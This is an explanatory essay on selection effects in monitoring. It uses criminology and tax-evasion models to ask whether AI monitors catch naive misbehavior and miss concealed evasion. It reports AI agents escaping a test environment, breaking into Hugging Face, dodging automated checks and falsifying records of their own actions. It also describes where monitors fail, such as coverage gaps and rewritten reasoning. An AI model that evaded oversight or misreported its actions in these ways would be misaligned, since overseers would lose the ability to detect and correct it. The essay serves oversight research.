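# Does monitoring catch naive misbehavior and miss sophisticated evasion?

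## What a monitor's catch shows and what it leaves out

A monitor is any person, rule or model that reviews conduct and flags suspected misbehavior. Examples include tax auditors, customs officers who open containers, police who patrol roads, and the statistical models that banks run over card payments. Companies that build AI systems also use software, usually another AI model, to review the work of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser) and flag apparent cheating, sabotage or break-ins. A monitor's catch is the set of cases it flags correctly. Its detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of actual misbehavior that it flags.

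Most knowledge of misbehavior comes from what monitors catch, which is nearly always only part of what happens. Criminologists call the undetected part the dark figure of crime, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI developers. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of the cases it has reported. At Anthropic, a first scan missed one of four incidents.

Gaps like these matter most if the missing cases differ from the known ones, which they may. Naive misbehavior, which involves no effort to avoid the monitor, should be easier to find than sophisticated evasion, which is misbehavior done in a way that makes detection less likely. When the caught cases differ systematically from all misbehavior because some kinds are easier to detect, the difference is a selection effect. Anyone who treats the caught cases as representative will then think wrongdoers are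 clumsier than they are.

### What an AI monitor reads

A monitor can examine an AI agent's actions, chain of thought and activations. The actions are the commands the agent runs, the messages it sends and the output it submits. The chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The activations are the numbers that pass through its network as it computes. People can't read activations directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in them associated with misbehavior.

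A monitor's catch from the same agents can vary considerably depending on what the monitor sees. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that access to reasoning raised the average detection rate of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, from 52% to 80%, cutting misses by more than half.

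That advantage requires the model to reason in text, the text to be readable, and the text to reflect the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat these as conditions that must all hold, any one of which can fail. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving. It can rise or fall, and OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026.

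Activations may help where a model does not put its misbehavior into words, although *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cautions that access to a model's own activations may be neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting its behavior. In one comparison that favors activations, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe on Qwen3-32B against a monitor with no special training for the task. The probe caught most of the calls in which an agent leaked information, while flagging 5.5% of calls from episodes in which the agent had refused to leak. The untrained monitor flagged 4.8% of those calls but caught only 10 of 38 leaks. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Someone with only the untrained monitor's log would have counted about a quarter of the leaks.

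### One count, two unknowns

The arithmetic behind all this is a single identity:

**cases caught = cases committed × detection rate**

Anyone who knows two of these quantities can work out the third, but a monitor's log gives only the one on the left. If an AI developer flags twice as many incidents this year as last, its models may be behaving worse or its monitors may be working better, and the count alone doesn't show which. A low count could likewise reflect good conduct or poor detection.

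*Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events* (Whitley, 2012) describes how United States border officials long used the number of people they apprehended as a stand-in for the number who crossed illegally. The border agency credited better operations where apprehensions at checkpoints rose, and deterrence, meaning that fear of detection had kept people from trying, where they fell. Either explanation might have been right in its own sector, but managers can't learn much from a measure they read as success whichever way it moves. Whitley, a former executive in the department that runs the border agency, wanted the apprehension rate instead, which is the share of attempts that officers stop. If officers stop half of all attempts, 50,000 apprehensions imply 100,000 attempts, and if they stop a fifth, the same count implies 250,000. Economists have worked on estimating such rates at least since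 *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990).

A single detection rate is still too simple, because it leaves out differences in how easy offenders are to catch. Whitley points out that records of apprehended drug smugglers may not represent all smugglers if officers more often stop the slow and the badly prepared. The identity then has to be applied separately to each kind of act, and the overall detection rate is an average across kinds.

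### A thousand acts

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people or AI agents commit 1,000 acts of misbehavior in a year. A monitor detects 90% of the 900 naive acts and 10% of the 100 sophisticated ones. Now suppose that the next year there are 700 naive acts and 300 sophisticated ones, and the monitor's detection rate for each type stays the same.

| | Acts | Detection rate | Caught | Missed | Share of catch |
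|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, naive | 900 | 90% | 810 | 90 | 98.8% |
| Year 1, sophisticated | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| **Year 1, all** | **1,000** | **82%** | **820** | **180** | |
| Year 2, naive | 700 | 90% | 630 | 70 | 95.5% |
| Year 2, sophisticated | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 | 4.5% |
| **Year 2, all** | **1,000** | **66%** | **660** | **340** | |

In the first year the monitor detects 82% of misbehavior overall, but sophisticated acts make up 10% of the misbehavior and 1.2% of the catch. The ratio of sophisticated to naive acts in the catch equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. Here that is 1/9 × 1/9, or 1/81. A weak monitor can therefore give a fair picture of the mix of misbehavior if it is equally weak on everything, while a strong one can give a badly skewed picture.

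The 10% also can't be seen from the 82% alone, and pooled results for real monitors have a similar problem. *A False Average* (2026) reports that monitors that read chains of thought are weaker on some kinds of reasoning than their pooled accuracy suggests. When cheating was accompanied by rewritten reasoning, their verdicts scored between 0.57 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

The second year's count is more misleading because the drop from 820 to 660 looks like good news. An official who still believed the monitor caught 82% of acts would divide 660 by 0.82, get about 805 acts, and announce that monitoring had prevented nearly 200, when it had prevented none. Real prevention could have produced the same count, because the monitor would also have caught 660 if about 178 naive acts had not happened.

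The share of sophisticated acts in the catch can help distinguish real prevention from a shift to more sophisticated misbehavior. That share would be about 1.5% in the second year under real prevention, and 4.5% if the acts had become more sophisticated. But someone has to sort the caught acts correctly into naive and sophisticated, and a monitor that had merely become better at spotting sophisticated acts would also raise that share.

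One more number in the table deserves attention. In the first year the monitor misses 180 acts, and half of them are naive.

### Four reasons for a miss

A monitor can miss misbehavior in four ways, and only one of them, deliberate evasion, counts as sophisticated evasion. A miss by itself is therefore not evidence that anybody hid anything.

Sometimes misbehavior goes uncaught because no monitor is running. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they were not running on those tests. The company adds that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim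 warrants some skepticism because OpenAI made it after the fact, and it acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that hindsight had improved the recall of its retrospective reviews.

Gaps in monitoring coverage are common, although some reported figures are high. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. They also describe a METR exercise at Anthropic, which found that internal monitoring skipped all traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed calls made by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Some gaps are deliberate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two ways to monitor internal coding agents, either with one monitor over nearly everything or with two layers that sample the riskiest categories more heavily. Sampling saves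 money but leaves some traffic unread, including any misbehavior in it.

In other cases the monitor fails to flag an act that is in plain view. Charnock and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested the monitors it uses during training against known reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended), the monitors reliably detected around 90%. They did not reliably detect the rest, though these were also in plain view. A monitor that lacks the knowledge to identify an act as wrong will miss it however openly the agent behaves, and will probably miss it again.

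When a monitor misses something by chance, a second look of the same quality may well find it. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1983), in *Inspections with Unknown Detection Probabilities*, studied factory lots in which inspectors check every item, but each inspector has some unknown probability of overlooking a defective unit. The paper's subtitle, "The Proofreader Problem", is apt because even good proofreaders miss misprints that nobody has tried to hide.

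Another reason is deliberate evasion, which also occurred in the Hugging Face incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, found that the agents had dodged automated checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face but had taken less trouble to hide from people. Charnock and colleagues report that, in the same investigation, agents had falsified the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. They also report that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because of restarts and runs that ended early. The incident thus involved at least two of the four reasons, and a tally of "undetected AI misbehavior" would have counted them together.

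An ignored alarm belongs in none of these groups. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, about two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. If the alert was correct, it counts as part of the monitor's catch, and the failure lay with whoever should have acted on it. Recording it as a miss would make the monitor look worse than it was.

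### Bias that was there already, and bias that monitoring creates

A selection effect can exist even if nobody reacts to the monitor, because some acts are harder to see than others. Statistical Engineering, a consultancy's website on inspection data, gives an example from the search for cracks in parts that are in service. Cracks do not adapt to inspection, but engineers who judge an inspection method by the cracks it found will still overrate it, because they cannot count the cracks it missed.

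This fixed bias also appears in AI. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 publicly verifiable failures of AI systems and found that 19 were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The groups are small, but none of the 4 infrastructure failures was silent, compared with 62% of the 13 safety and compliance failures. A subtly wrong answer usually doesn't set off an alert the way a crashed server does. Public reporting is also skewed, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers accounts of deceptive AI behavior from the social network X, warns that its cases lean toward behavior dramatic enough for someone to post about.

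A fixed bias in detection distorts estimates of how much misbehavior occurs and of what kinds, but it can leave trends intact. If the detection rates and the mix of acts stay the same, a 10% fall in the number of acts caught means a 10% fall in misbehavior, however much the monitor misses.

Created bias arises when people or models change what they do because of the monitor, as happened with the 200 acts in the second year of the example. GRSP's draft analysis *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (2026) found that unmarked patrol cars detect offences more efficiently than marked ones. One likely reason is that drivers behave when they can see the police. We can't tell from the figures whether those drivers gave up speeding or put it off for a few miles. Putting it off would be displacement, meaning misbehavior that moves to another place, time, target or method because of monitoring.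 In legal theory, Sanchirico's article in the *NYU Law Review* also separates the effect of enforcement on efforts to avoid detection from its effect on the underlying violations.

AI models can learn to react to monitoring during training, which makes a model do more of whatever earns reward. *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is "not a passive measurement" once its output changes an agent's reward. OpenAI has warned that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning may not stop the bad behavior.

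People disagree about how much bias monitoring creates and whether that bias makes the monitor ineffective. One view is that monitoring drives capable wrongdoers to hide what they do, so the monitor may catch less even though misbehavior is at least as common and much harder to find. Another is that monitoring prevents more misbehavior than it displaces, because most wrongdoers who meet an obstacle give up or do less. A third view, specific to AI models, is that even capable deception leaves traces a monitor can read, above all in the chain of thought.

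## The view that monitoring drives the capable into concealment

Someone who wants to break a monitored rule can risk being caught, give up, or try to make detection less likely. Anyone able to hide a violation has a reason to do so if the reduction in expected punishment outweighs the effort and expense. Theorists were slow to study this. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) complained that legal scholars focused too much on how investigators uncover evidence and too little on how violators hide it. Sanchirico argued that penalties discourage violations but also give people who still commit them a reason to put more resources into concealment. Allowing for concealment substantially changes the conclusions of tax evasion models.

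### Evasion without concealment

Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, treated evasion as a gamble. A taxpayer has a true income W, which the tax office doesn't know, and owes tax at rate t. The taxpayer leaves an amount e off the return. If nobody notices, the taxpayer is better off than an honest one by te. If the tax office finds out, it charges a penalty rate θ, higher than t, on the missing income, which leaves the taxpayer worse off than an honest one by (θ − t)e. Where p is the chance of discovery and U is the utility of after-tax income, the taxpayer picks the e that maximizes

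**(1 − p) × U[(1 − t)W + te] + p × U[(1 − t)W − (θ − t)e]**

The first unreported dollar brings an expected gain of t − pθ, where t is the tax rate, p is the chance of discovery and θ is the penalty rate, so the taxpayer evades some tax whenever t > pθ. Sandmo points out in *An Evasive Topic* that this condition doesn't depend on how much the taxpayer dislikes risk, though that dislike does affect how much they evade. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, evasion pays if the chance of discovery is below one half.

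Monitoring can only help in this model, because evasion falls when either p or θ rises. Critics objected that tax offices audit well under 10% of returns, so the model wrongly predicts that nearly everyone will cheat. Sandmo answers that people may overestimate their chance of being caught, and that employers in most Western countries report wages directly, which puts p close to 1 for most workers. Conscience and the fear of disgrace may also deter people. Under all of these explanations, the taxpayer still has no control over p.

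### Paying for a lower chance of detection

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, added that control to explain why random audits had found so little evasion among the richest Americans. In their model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost for a strategy that makes detection less likely. The probability of detection is the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that the auditor finds the evasion. Earlier models had implicitly set the second probability to 1.

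Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tax office audits 10% of returns, and that its auditors always find open evasion but find concealed evasion only one time in five. Concealment then cuts the chance of detection from 10% to 2%. If concealment costs $20,000, a taxpayer who cares only about the average outcome will pay for it when detection would cost them more than $250,000 in back taxes and penalties, because 8% of $250,000 is $20,000. The expected saving from concealment would be only $4,000 for someone with $50,000 at risk, but $80,000 for someone with $1 million at risk.

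If the tax office doubles its audit rate to 20%, concealment cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 4%, and the break-even point falls to $125,000. Taxpayers with between $125,000 and $250,000 at risk, who would have evaded openly before, now have a reason to hide their evasion if they continue. Nobody would pay for concealment if there were no audits.

Guyton and colleagues prove both effects more generally. Above some level of income concealment always pays, because its fixed cost becomes a trivial share of a large enough income. And if the tax office gets better at detecting unconcealed evasion but not concealed evasion, concealment becomes more attractive. They add that better audits might encourage still more sophisticated concealment, if any is available.

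The result about income depends on the assumption that the share of income a taxpayer would evade without concealment does not shrink toward zero as income grows. This assumption fails for people who would evade the same dollar amount at any income, or if penalties are heavy enough to deter everyone. Guyton and colleagues consider it realistic because harsh penalties such as prison are rare and because concealment is widespread among top earners. The second reason is partly circular, since they built the model to explain that concealment. They also note that people at all income levels conceal self-employment income by taking cash.

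If the model is right, audits can make the group that evades more tax appear to evade less. Suppose ordinary earners evade tax on 5% of their income and auditors find four fifths of it, while top earners evade tax on 10% and auditors find one fifth. The audits would then show evasion on 4% of ordinary earners' income and 2% of top earners' income.

### Sell openly, hide or stop

In tax models, people usually choose how much to evade. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) models a simpler decision, which shows more clearly who hides violations and who stops committing them. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces, and each day of the ban a market vendor decides whether to sell it anyway.

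Let v be the vendor's gain from selling, F the fine, and q the chance of an inspection as the vendor perceives it. Hiding the fish costs c, partly because shoppers buy less of what they can't see, and it defeats an inspection with probability g. Inspectors always catch open sales. The vendor is indifferent to risk and compares three expected payoffs:

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Sell openly | v − qF |
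| Sell and hide | v − c − q(1 − g)F |
| Don't sell | 0 |

Hiding saves an expected qgF in fines and costs c, so it beats open selling when **q > c/(Fg)**. It beats stopping when v − c exceeds the remaining expected fines, or **q < (v − c)/(F(1 − g))**. Vendors hide only when q is between these two thresholds, which is possible only if c(1 − g) < g(v − c), or **g > c/v**. If hiding costs 30% of the gain, it must defeat more than 30% of inspections to be the best choice at some inspection rate. A vendor whose hiding is less effective than that sells openly until q reaches v/F and then stops.

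If v = 10, F = 100 and c = 3, hiding is only ever worthwhile for a seller whose g is above 0.3. A skilled seller with g = 0.6 sells openly when the inspection chance is below 5%, hides when it is between 5% and 17.5%, and stops selling above that. An unskilled seller with g = 0.2 never hides, and stops selling at 10%. The table shows the results over 100 days in a market with one seller of each kind, if both judge the inspection chance correctly.

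| Inspection chance | Unskilled seller | Skilled seller | Illegal sales (seller-days) | Expected fines | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Sells openly | Sells openly | 200 | 8.0 | 4.0% |
| 8% | Sells openly | Hides | 200 | 11.2 | 5.6% |
| 12% | Stops | Hides | 100 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 18% | Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 | n/a |

At 4%, the skilled seller misbehaves as naively as anyone else because hiding isn't worth the effort. So an offender's ability to hide misbehavior may not show until monitoring gives them a reason to use it.

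At an 8% inspection rate, the unskilled seller is fined on 8% of days and the skilled one on 3.2%. They offend equally often, but the skilled seller receives only 29% of the fines. At 12%, only the skilled seller still offends, so inspectors catch a smaller share of the illegal sales even though they visit 50% more often.

The record of who gets caught is most distorted in the middle of the range. At 4% it represents the two sellers fairly, and at 12% it does again because only one offender is left. A real market has many levels of skill and wouldn't divide so neatly, but the example suggests that the record is most misleading under moderate monitoring, which is enough to make hiding worthwhile but too little to make the unskilled quit.

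Higher stakes can mean a bigger gain or a bigger fine, and the two have different effects. If v doubles to 20, g only has to exceed 0.15 for hiding to be worthwhile, and even the unskilled seller will hide when the inspection chance is between 15% and 21.25%. Doubling the fine instead halves every threshold, so sellers start hiding, and quit, at lower inspection chances. At a 4% inspection chance, a fine of 200 would push the skilled seller from open selling into hiding, while the unskilled one would keep selling openly. The expected number of fines would then fall from 8 to 5.6 per 100 days with no change in illegal sales.

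Some theorists even argue that tougher enforcement can increase crime. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that more punishment or enforcement need not deter offenders who can pay to avoid detection. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds conditions under which more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests and possibly more crimes. With g fixed, the vendor model can't produce an increase, because a higher q or F can only make sellers stop offending. An increase becomes possible if offenders buy concealment once and use it many times. A heavier fine can lead an offender to buy a good hiding place, and each extra offence then costs less than it did before the fine went up.

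### How inspections teach

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak assume that g rises with every inspection a vendor receives, up to a ceiling below 1, as vendors learn where the inspectors' methods have gaps. In their model, a vendor learns from each visit regardless of whether they were selling openly, hiding or selling nothing that day. This simplification is reasonable where vendors can watch inspectors work.

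An inspection also raises q. Vendors start with a rough guess about how often inspectors come and update it by counting. In effect, the guess is a set of imagined days, α₀ with a visit and α₁ without, to which they add the real days. After t − 1 real days and Y visits, the perceived chance of a visit on a given day is (α₀ + Y)/(α₀ + α₁ + t − 1). A vendor who starts with 1 visit in 20 imagined days, and then sees 3 visits in 10 real days, moves from 5% to 4/30, or about 13%.

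Each inspection therefore frightens the seller, who also learns something from it. While g is below c/v, what they learn is useless, so an inspection can only deter. Once g passes c/v, another inspection could raise or lower sales. In the example above, the unskilled seller who stopped selling when the chance of inspection reached 12% would start again, this time hiding the sales, once inspections had raised g from 0.2 to about 0.42.

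Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak simulated this with a g that stays near zero for the first few visits, rises to 0.35 at the sixth and nearly reaches its ceiling of 0.7 by the eighth. Illegal sales fell quickly when inspections began, then rose as vendors learned. The simulations also compared a 50% chance of inspection per period with a 30% chance. Illegal sales fell faster at first with the 50% chance, but vendors learned sooner, and between periods 12 and 24 they sold more than vendors facing the 30% chance. After period 24, they sold less again.

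It reversed because vendors eventually have nothing left to learn. By then they know the true inspection chance and g is at its ceiling, so a vendor stops selling for good if q exceeds (v − c)/(F(1 − g)) at that ceiling. With the simulation's numbers, that threshold is about 26% for even the keenest vendor, so both schedules would eventually end all sales. Hiding is therefore temporary in this simulation, but it could still do a lot of damage if it outlasts the fishing ban or if whoever pays the inspectors loses patience before it ends.

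Long-run deterrence also depends on where inspectors go. Suppose our skilled seller, who quits when the chance of inspection exceeds 17.5%, alternates between two markets, and the authority has enough inspectors for chances that add up to 20%. An even split gives 10% in each market, and the seller hides in both. Putting all 20% into one market ends sales there and leaves the other uninspected, which is displacement but still halves illegal sales. If the total is 36%, an even split ends sales in both. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove this result in general. In the short run, they expect unpredictable inspections to do better under most assumptions, because vendors who learn a fixed schedule sell where the inspectors aren't.

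### Predictions and weak points

If the view is right, open misbehavior should fall more than total misbehavior when monitoring begins or gets tougher. Concealment should be most common among people who have a lot to gain and among those who have been monitored often. Some of the early benefit of monitoring should fade, unless the monitor learns too. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested their version of the view in a randomized trial in Chile's markets, where some vendors did start concealing their behavior.

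The models show that concealment can be profitable, but not that it usually is. Hiding may cost too much. If c were 6 in the example instead of 3, even the skilled seller would have no reason to hide and would quit at 10%, like the unskilled one. Sanchirico recommends making hiding harder. Because punishing cover-ups tends to make people cover up the cover-up, Sanchirico prefers investigative procedures that exploit offenders' limited memory and reasoning and their fragile agreements with one another. *Controlling Avoidance*, by Tabbach and Nussim, likewise finds that making avoidance more expensive in advance, for instance with a tax, weakens the incentive to engage in it.

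Offenders may also never learn enough to evade monitoring. The Chilean fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings for the average vendor, plus the confiscated fish, so a vendor could pay it and return knowing more about how to avoid detection. An offender who goes to prison, or whose bank closes the account, gets fewer chances to learn. An AI model in training can encounter the same monitor thousands of times, so it could become unusually good at evasion if training teaches it to hide at all. Inspectors can learn too, but in the vendor model their methods stay fixed while the vendors improve.

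Offenders also don't always know how much effort goes into catching them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* distinguishes offenders by what they know about that effort, not by their skill at hiding. Sophisticated offenders know how much effort the authority makes, while naive ones rely on their own impressions unless the authority reveals it. When many people overestimate the effort, the authority may do best to make little effort and not disclose it. Its monitoring would then deter many people who could have offended without being caught, including some who might have been good at hiding.

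Heavy enough enforcement deters everyone, as the 18% row of the table shows, except offenders who hide almost perfectly. With the example's numbers, a seller whose hiding defeats more than 93% of inspections would keep selling even if inspectors came every day, and only a larger fine or a costlier hiding place would stop them. The theory takes as given how many people have that much skill, or even the 30% that makes hiding worth considering.

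## The view that monitoring prevents more wrongdoing than it displaces

For decades, criminologists have studied how many offenders adapt, mostly by looking at what happens after police or property owners make a crime harder to commit. They usually conclude that adapting is less common than people expect.

### Why an offender might stop

The disagreement over displacement starts with the causes of crime. If people offend because of unemployment, upbringing or a criminal disposition, someone who can't burgle one house will burgle another, since a better lock doesn't remove the cause. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) contrasts this with rational choice theory, in which people offend to meet some need after weighing the effort, risk and reward. Under that theory, blocking one crime leads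 to another only if the next-best crime still seems worth committing.

Wrongdoing that monitoring prevents in one place often doesn't move elsewhere. A guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant shop to steal the odd item if the local supermarket tightens its security. Commuters who can no longer speed on their usual road probably won't take a less convenient one just to speed.

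Offenders also know some places and methods much better than others. They know the ways in and out near home, and according to the guide, displacement is likely to decline with distance from the original spot. Most offenders learned their methods from associates or from their own past crimes, so switching methods requires them to learn new ones. According to the guide, career criminals are more likely than opportunists to make that effort, and people who steal for money or to feed an addiction are likely to look for something else that pays about as well. The criminologists therefore accept that some offenders adapt, but argue that this replaces less crime than the monitoring prevented.

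Monitoring may even reduce crime it doesn't cover, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders rarely know where a patrol's area ends or how long the patrol will last, so fear of detection may deter them on neighboring streets too. Others may decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort.

### What can move, and how to measure it

Suppose police start patrolling a housing estate at night. Burglars might move to the next estate (displacement of place), work by day (time), pick shops instead of homes (target), get in some other way (method), or give up burglary and steal cars (type of offense). If the burglars quit, other people might take over the opportunities they left (displacement of offender).

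Displacement to other places is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers count crimes before and after extra policing begins in the target area, in a buffer around it that gets no extra policing, and in a control area far enough away to show what would have happened anyway.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected from the control trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 120 | 180 | −60 |
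| Buffer | 300 | 285 | 270 | +15 |
| Control | 1,000 | 900 | | |

Crime in the control area fell by 10%. Relative to that trend, the patrols prevented 60 crimes in the target area and moved 15 into the buffer, for a net reduction of 45. A researcher without a control area would have seen crimes in the buffer fall from 300 to 285 and might have reported a diffusion of benefits.

The weighted displacement quotient puts this into one number. With A, B and C for crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, and 0 and 1 for before and after, it is

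**(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)**

In the example, the quotient is −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented crime moved nearby. If crime in the target area fell relative to the control, a positive quotient suggests diffusion, one between 0 and −1 suggests partial displacement, and one below −1 means displacement outweighed the gain.

The result depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of the buffer and control areas. A narrow buffer misses crimes that moved further away, while normal variation in crime can hide a small increase in a wide one. If burglars move into the control area, its crime count rises and the patrols look more effective than they were.

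### What 102 evaluations found

The best-known review, Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This means changing a setting so that crime there takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward, for instance with better locks, cameras or street closures. Some evaluations checked several areas or types of crime, which gave 574 observations in total. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of these and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

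| What might have moved | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The near tie in the bottom row comes from the figures for place. Among the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 84 (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Criminologists' confidence that benefits spread at least as often as crime moves therefore depends on data on movement from place to place, the kind they have studied most.

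These percentages also count large and small effects equally. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, according to an appendix to the guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Some of the findings behind the 26% may be due to chance, and some of the evaluations that found nothing may have been too small to detect an effect.

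Only 13 studies had enough data to compare displacement with the reduction in crime in the target area. Where crime moved to another place in those studies, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the projects still reduced crime overall. This is the most direct evidence in the review that monitoring prevents more wrongdoing than it displaces, but it comes from few studies and covers only movement between places.

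### Police patrols and the next street

Bowers and colleagues repeated the exercise for policing that concentrates on small areas. They found 44 studies, 25 of which had no control area. For the 16 with usable data, they calculated odds ratios by dividing the crime count before the policing by the count after, then dividing the result by the same ratio for the control area. An odds ratio above 1 means that crime fell by more than in the control area.

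Some studies offered several possible results, so Bowers and colleagues ran the analysis once with the most favorable and once with the least favorable. The average ratio for target areas was 1.39 in the first analysis and 1.15 in the second, so crime was 28% or 13% lower than the control trend would predict. For buffers, the ratios were 1.14 and 1.04, or 12% and 4% lower, and the smaller figure could easily be chance. If much crime had moved into the buffers, their average ratios should have been below 1.

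Crime may have moved beyond the neighboring areas. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), Telep and colleagues examined this possibility by reviewing 43 studies of larger areas. They combined data from 20 of the studies and found a significant fall in crime and no significant displacement or diffusion.

In *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, a more recent survey of 17 systematic reviews, Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024) conclude that crime prevention focused on particular places does not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. The reported reductions in crime include about 10% for cameras and 34% for problem-oriented policing, in which police analyze a specific problem and design a response to it. The survey includes the reviews by Bowers and by Telep, so its conclusion isn't independent of theirs.

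Most of this research looked for displacement as an afterthought. *Does crime just move around the corner?* (*Criminology*, 2006) reports a study designed to find it, in Jersey City, New Jersey. In a later summary, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010), Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues explain that they chose one site with a lot of street prostitution and another with drug dealing and violence. They expected people who needed the money to keep offending, so displacement had a good chance of appearing at these sites.

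Police targeted each site with extra officers, arrests and measures such as fencing off a wooded area. The researchers drew two buffers around each site, one next to it and one further out, and told officers not to give the buffers extra attention. Trained observers recorded what they saw on single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, over 6,000 times. The main results therefore didn't rely on police records, although the researchers used citywide calls to the police to adjust for general trends because they had no control sites.

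In the first month, observed prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% and observed drug activity by 55%. Neither moved into the buffers. Prostitution there fell by between 38% and 64% after adjustment, depending on the buffer and the period. Drug activity there also fell, but it had been so rare that the change was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Interviews with people arrested at the two sites help explain why. They lived nearby and had friends and customers there, and drug sellers feared violence if they worked on someone else's turf. Only three prostitutes and six people from the drug site, about one in ten of each group, reported moving. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers found interviewees through arrests in the target areas and so were less likely to reach anyone who had moved away completely.

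### Bogotá

The largest trial on the question was less encouraging. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither, for eight months. They found modest effects on the treated streets and signs that crime, especially property crime, had moved nearby. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

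In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2019, Blattman and colleagues reported that police time rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day on 756 streets, each the stretch between two intersections. Their best estimate was that both measures together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while total reported crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2%. The uncertainty was wide enough to include no change.

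Property crime rose by an estimated 990 and violent crime fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief will still want money on the next street, whereas someone about to start a fight may calm down and not start one later. They cite similar results for other offenses with lasting motives, such as Mexican drug trafficking that moved to nearby municipalities and drunk drivers in India who took routes without checkpoints.

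If the estimate is right, about 900 displaced crimes were spread over nearly 78,000 nearby streets, or roughly one per 87 streets in eight months. A study with a few dozen streets could not detect an increase that small, and Blattman and colleagues note that the median study of hot spots policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. They think the earlier research, taken together, is still compatible with large harmful spillovers.

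The Bogotá trial doesn't overturn the criminologists' view. Its main estimate is imprecise, and the patrols did little even where they took place, so there was little gain for displacement to offset. Reported crime did fall by 45.6% on the small group of 75 streets that received both patrols and better services, according to the summary in CEBCP's *Micro Places*. The trial does weaken the claim that benefits usually spread, at least for crimes people commit for money. This matters because sophisticated evasion also tends to involve lasting motives like money.

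### Moves that the count can't follow

Nearly all of this evidence depends on somebody noticing the crime. Of the 44 studies that Bowers and colleagues reviewed, 35 used crimes recorded by police and only one used direct observation. If offenders switch to a method that nobody records, the switch will look like prevention. The police guide acknowledges that research may undercount displacement for this reason, such as when offenders switch to internet fraud, which is harder to detect, or to shoplifting, which few victims report.

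How much this matters depends on who reports the crime. Most burglary victims call the police however the burglar got in, so a burglary is still counted when the burglar uses a new method of entry. For offenses without a complaining victim, such as drug sales, smuggling, most tax evasion and much cheating by AI agents, the record contains little beyond what the monitor catches.

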